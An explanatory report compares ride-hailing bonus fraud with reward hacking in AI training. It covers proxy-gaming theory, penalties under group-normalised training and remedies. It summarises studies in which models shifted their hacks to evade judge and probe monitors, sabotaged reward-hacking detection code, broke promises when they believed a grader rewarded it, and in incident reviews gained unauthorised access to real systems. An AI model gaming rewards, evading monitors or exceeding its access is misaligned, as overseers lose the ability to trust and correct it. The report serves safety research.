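Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, every proxy can be gamed in principle except in two cases. In the first, either the proxy or the true reward is constant, so nothing the agent does affects it. In the second, the proxy ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward, but a company that could measure something that accurate would not need a proxy.

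Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot has to decide once and for all which rooms to clean, it has eight options, and no switch between them raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. This changes when the robot can toss a coin:

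| What the robot does each day | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin, and cleans the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that stops cleaning the kitchen and starts cleaning the attic with 50% probability raises its proxy reward from 0 to 0.5, while the owner gets half as much cleaning. The general proof relies on the proxy and the true reward both being weighted sums of how often the agent does each thing. Unless the two sets of weights agree on every trade-off, some change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't solve the problem. But if the agent has a finite list of policies to choose from, a useful proxy that can't be gamed always exists.

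Under the payment rule in *Driver Surge Pricing*, a driver provably gains nothing by refusing trips. This doesn't contradict the theorem, partly because the driver in the model can only accept or refuse. The proof also only has to show that accepting every trip earns the most, whereas Skalse and colleagues require every increase in the proxy to be harmless, even when it comes from switching from one bad strategy to another.

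The modest goal is reasonable for an experienced driver, who will probably settle on whatever pays best. It is less reassuring in reinforcement learning, because training often ends before the agent reaches the best policy. The policy it ends with may score higher than an earlier one but do the intended task worse.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only fault is giving a low score to some excellent behaviour that no agent would ever find. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a worse outcome than ordinary behaviour would. Completed trips fit this definition well, since they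 were probably a good measure of passengers served until Uber began paying large bonuses for them.

Even with these reservations, the theorem suggests that a better reward formula is rarely enough for an agent with many options. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit what the agent can do or how hard it optimises. Designers can limit the agent's options by sealing off the test environment, and limit its optimisation by stopping training early. A ride-hailing platform has no way to stop its drivers' learning early.

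### Paying for one task among several

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's attention, paying more for performance on a measured task draws effort away from the others. A driver who gets a bonus for the number of trips has a reason to hurry, and the company can't easily measure how carefully he drives. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus.

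A fixed wage works only because most people do a reasonable job without being paid for each part of it. The equivalent for a model in training is a constant reward, which is one of the two safe cases in the theorem because the model learns nothing from it.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong incentives for the first job can't harm the second. AI developers mostly do the opposite, training a single model on both programming problems with exact tests and open-ended work that is hard to grade.

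Another remedy is to leave people uncertain about how they will be rewarded. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) analysed an employee who has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, although his employer does not. If he also knows how much each task pays, he can concentrate on whichever suits him, but uncertainty about the pay gives him a reason to divide his effort more evenly.

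Suppose an employer wants some of both tasks, A and B, and will pay $20 a unit for only one of them, chosen by a coin toss after the work is finished. In ten hours, a worker can produce ten units of A or nine of B:

| How the worker spends ten hours | Pay if the coin picks A | Pay if the coin picks B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | $200 | $0 | $100 |
| Half on each | $100 | $90 | $95 |

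Most people would accept earning $5 less on average to avoid the risk of earning nothing, so they would do both tasks. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most on average, so it would push a model to put all its effort into A. The remedy relies on people's dislike of risk, which ordinary training does not give a model.

Hidden tests can still help, but for a different reason. A model can't tailor its answer to a test it has neither seen nor guessed. But uncertainty about how answers are scored can also backfire. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so partly because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers.

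### The remedies compared

Nobody seems to have published a remedy-by-remedy comparison of ride-hailing fraud and reward hacking, so the judgements in the last column are original to this report.

| Remedy | On ride-hailing platforms | With AI models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller rewards | Fake trips stop paying when the platform no longer funds them | A zero or constant reward teaches nothing, but partial credit and easier tasks make honest work more competitive | Only in a changed form |
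| Redesigned formula | Flat surge gives drivers less reason to refuse short trips, but doesn't stop joint log-offs | Helps if the model has few options, and fails if it can reach the tests or the score | Partly |
| Detection | Finds many fakes, but cheats adapt within weeks and honest drivers suffer from mistakes | False alarms cost less, but penalties can teach the model to evade the monitor | Yes, depending on what happens to flagged attempts |
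| Delayed payment and clawback | The platform can hold money until it has checked, but seldom recovers money already spent | The developer can delay a score, but can't take back what the model has learned from it | Delay does, clawback mostly doesn't |
| Bans | Cost a driver work, unless he returns under another name | The developer can withdraw every copy at once, but a later model may learn the same trick | As containment, not as a threat |
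| Loophole search | Difficult, because the company doesn't control the streets | The developer can search and repair the environment before training | Yes, and it works better |

Detection, clawback and bans are the hardest to judge, because their value depends on what the penalty does to whoever receives it.

### Why a larger penalty can't make up for weak detection

A penalty deters a driver who can foresee it. He may hear that Uber has banned a colleague and stop faking trips before anyone catches him, or avoid a trick he has never tried. A model in training is penalized only after it cheats and a monitor detects it. The penalty then changes the model directly, whether or not the model could have predicted it.

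Changing a model has a large advantage over banning a driver because the change affects every later attempt by every copy, while a ban affects only that driver and whoever hears about it.

However, developers can't make up for poor detection with harsh penalties as easily as platforms can. In the earlier example, a driver gained $80 by staging trips to reach a $100 bonus, and a $120 penalty deterred her if the platform caught more than 20% of such cheats. If the platform caught only 5%, it could raise the penalty to $1,320 and deter her just as well.

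A common training method makes a model attempt the same exercise several times and compares the results. As Ward and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's spread. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose all 16 attempts at an exercise are hacks worth 3.5 points, and the monitor flags one of them and deducts 3 points:

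| Attempts | Reward | Effect after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hacks the monitor missed | 3.5 | +0.26 each |
| 1 hack the monitor flagged | 0.5 | −3.87 |

If the deduction were 3,000 points instead of 3, the numbers in the last column would be the same. They add up to zero, so this group of attempts teaches the model only whatever distinguishes the flagged hack from the 15 that the monitor missed, and doesn't discourage hacking in general.

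When the group also includes honest attempts, a larger penalty makes the honest ones look better by comparison, which is consistent with the finding that larger penalties suppressed cheating more. But the scaling limits how much one flagged attempt can count, whereas a driver's fear of a fine can keep growing with the fine, at least until it exceeds what he owns.

Wong and colleagues found that their model's hacks changed when they penalised those flagged by a judge, a larger language model. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge, and the share with labelled test cases printed rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly more likely to miss hacks with these features, although the correlation was very weak.

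When a probe monitored the model's internal activity, the model first moved towards hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Later, its internal activity changed in a way that also lowered the probe's readings. A driver can choose a deserted street where no other car will receive the fake request, but he has no equivalent of this later change.

Training can also spread behaviour that has no effect on the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a simple agent that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depends only on an action's hidden quality, but one trait is more common among the better actions. Because training reinforces the whole action, it can make the trait more common too. By contrast, a driver who happened to have the radio on during his best-paid trips usually wouldn't conclude that the radio had increased his pay.

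### Cheating that carries over to other work

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may start to misbehave elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

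A fake trip that Uber overlooks costs the company a fare and a bonus, but nothing in the ride-hailing cases suggests that collecting such bonuses turned honest drivers into saboteurs. When a developer overlooks a model's hack, the hack may also change how the model behaves on unrelated work, including finding other hacks.

Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training helped, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With that permission, the model still cheated on the tasks, but most of its other misconduct disappeared, plausibly because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to break rules. A platform couldn't use this remedy on drivers, because drivers with permission to fake trips would fake more of them.

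When Ward and colleagues tried this kind of instruction in their number game, it reduced the cheating that remained after training but did not eliminate it.

### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

A capable model may develop something like a driver's foresight. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to see from outside because, if the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking one both behave honestly.

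To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a programming task that it could complete by breaking the promise:

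| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The pattern was similar on a task that tempted the model to falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks, on four versions of the model from the same run. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. Their choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

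Training a model to cheat had the same effect. On one choice of programming style, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

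The late version of o3 resembles a driver who responds to incentives. It mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so deterrence should work on it. But its good behaviour would then last only as long as it expected a grader to reward it.

Højmark and colleagues explain why further training may not solve this. A developer would normally add tasks on which the proxy and the real aim conflict, and reward the right choice. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also makes the right choice, so there is nothing to penalise. The added training may only teach it more about what graders check. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that.

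More varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose training includes 50 equally common kinds of task, each with its own loophole. A trick that exploits one loophole helps on 2% of tasks, while a habit of working out what the grader checks could help on all of them. With only one kind of task, the trick would help as often as the habit, and the model would probably learn the trick instead if it tried it more often at first.

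*Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more variety it needs to take over, but with enough variety it can take over even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for why traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

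This is still a prediction, and it may depend on the kind of variety, since varied safety training helped in the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues. But it is awkward for developers, who need varied tasks to make a model generally useful. A ride-hailing company doesn't have this problem, because its drivers already know that somebody decides their pay.

### Taking back what a model has learned

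A platform that discovers a fake trip a month later can deduct the money from the driver's next payment. Deducting reward wouldn't help a developer who discovers a hack that late, because training used the reward only to adjust the model's parameters, and the adjusted model produced every later attempt.

The developer can instead go back to an earlier version of the model. If a hack appeared at step 100 of training and an auditor noticed it at step 300, the developer can restore the version from step 100, repair the environment and repeat the 200 steps. This is expensive and discards whatever the model learned without the hack in those steps, but it completely undoes the hack's effects. No court order has completely undone the effects of fraud on DoorDash. Restoring an earlier version works only if the developer can tell when the hack began.

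Ward and colleagues' method is the closest equivalent to a clawback. It lets flagged attempts change only a removable set of parameters. In their number game, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts with that set in place, and almost never after they deleted it. The flags contributed to this drop, because the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts when they trained the removable parameters and the rest on every attempt before deleting the removable ones.

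The method resembles paying suspicious earnings into a separate account and later closing it. The behavior still has to look suspicious during training, so the method can't respond to evidence that turns up a month later. Testing has also been limited. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments used small models and simple monitors.

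Withdrawing a model is the closest equivalent to banning a driver. It removes every copy at once, but the model's influence can survive in its successors' training data, as it did when Khalifa and colleagues trained new models on an older model's solutions. A developer who withdraws a model for cheating therefore needs to check what other models have learned from it.

### What complete records can and can't do

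Developers can keep a record of everything a model reads, writes and does in training, and search it again when they learn what to look for. Uber has records of trips, but it can't go back to a past trip in Chengdu to check whether there was a passenger in the car.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. In July 2026 the company looked through about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The tests were meant to be simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January, in transcripts the search had missed.

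The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. At a minute per transcript, the review would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work, so using a model was the only practical option. But Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models and may share their blind spots. The first scan could also have missed signs that nobody had thought to look for.

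Good records don't ensure that anyone notices a problem in time. The January case went undetected for about seven months, even though Anthropic had the transcript throughout.

### How many failures each can afford

A ride-hailing company can treat some fraud as a business expense. If Uber's estimate that 3% of its trips in China were fake was right, the fraud cost it less than 3 yuan per booking. Spending 10 yuan per booking to eliminate the remaining fraud would be foolish, especially if the extra checks led to more wrongful suspensions.

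Much of the cheating by AI models is equally tolerable. A wrong solution to a practice exercise harms nobody, and a developer can discard it. But some failures can't be averaged out in this way. The four cases at Anthropic amount to one in about 120 million of the transcripts it searched. Any fraud team would be proud of that rate, yet each case was a break-in at a real organisation. (Most of those transcripts gave the model no chance of reaching the internet, so the rate says little about how often models misbehave when they can.)

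*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames the company's own security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault could also describe a driver who ruins other people's evening to reach his thirtieth trip, but a driver can do only limited damage in one evening.

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and attempt something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000. A monitor that stops 99% of these attempts lets one through each day. That would be an excellent result for fake trips, but if the attempts are attacks on hospital networks, one a day is far too many, and the developer also has to limit what the agents can reach.

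### Are models easier or harder to police?

Cheating is arguably easier to control in models than in drivers. A developer can search the environment for loopholes, record everything, read the model's internal activity, and repeat the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed. Mistakes also do less harm. Uber faces a fine of €825 million for letting software block drivers by itself, whereas a developer can discard half of a model's honest attempts without depriving anyone of a day's pay. And a successful correction applies to every copy of the model.

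Developers may already be making progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a fall in detected cheating has the same ambiguity as Grab's claim to have cut fraud by 80%. The models may cheat less, or they may be better at recognising a test.

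The same control may also make models harder to police than drivers. Because developers train the model against their own checks, any weakness in those checks shapes what it learns. Each driver has to find a trick or buy it, and many never try. A training run makes millions of attempts, and once one kind of hack succeeds, all copies of the model become more likely to use it. Investigators can also understand the methods drivers use, whereas a developer's best model may use a method that neither the staff nor a weaker monitor recognises.

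Cheating by learning agents may be easier or harder to control than cheating by drivers, depending mostly on whether the developer can check the result. On a programming exercise with a known solution and a sealed environment, the developer has better tools than Uber ever had, and cheating should be easier to control than fake trips were. On long, open-ended work in the outside world, the developer can't rerun the situation and often can't tell good work from a convincing imitation. The developer is then in much the same position as Uber with its trip log, except that the agent may be more capable than the people checking it.
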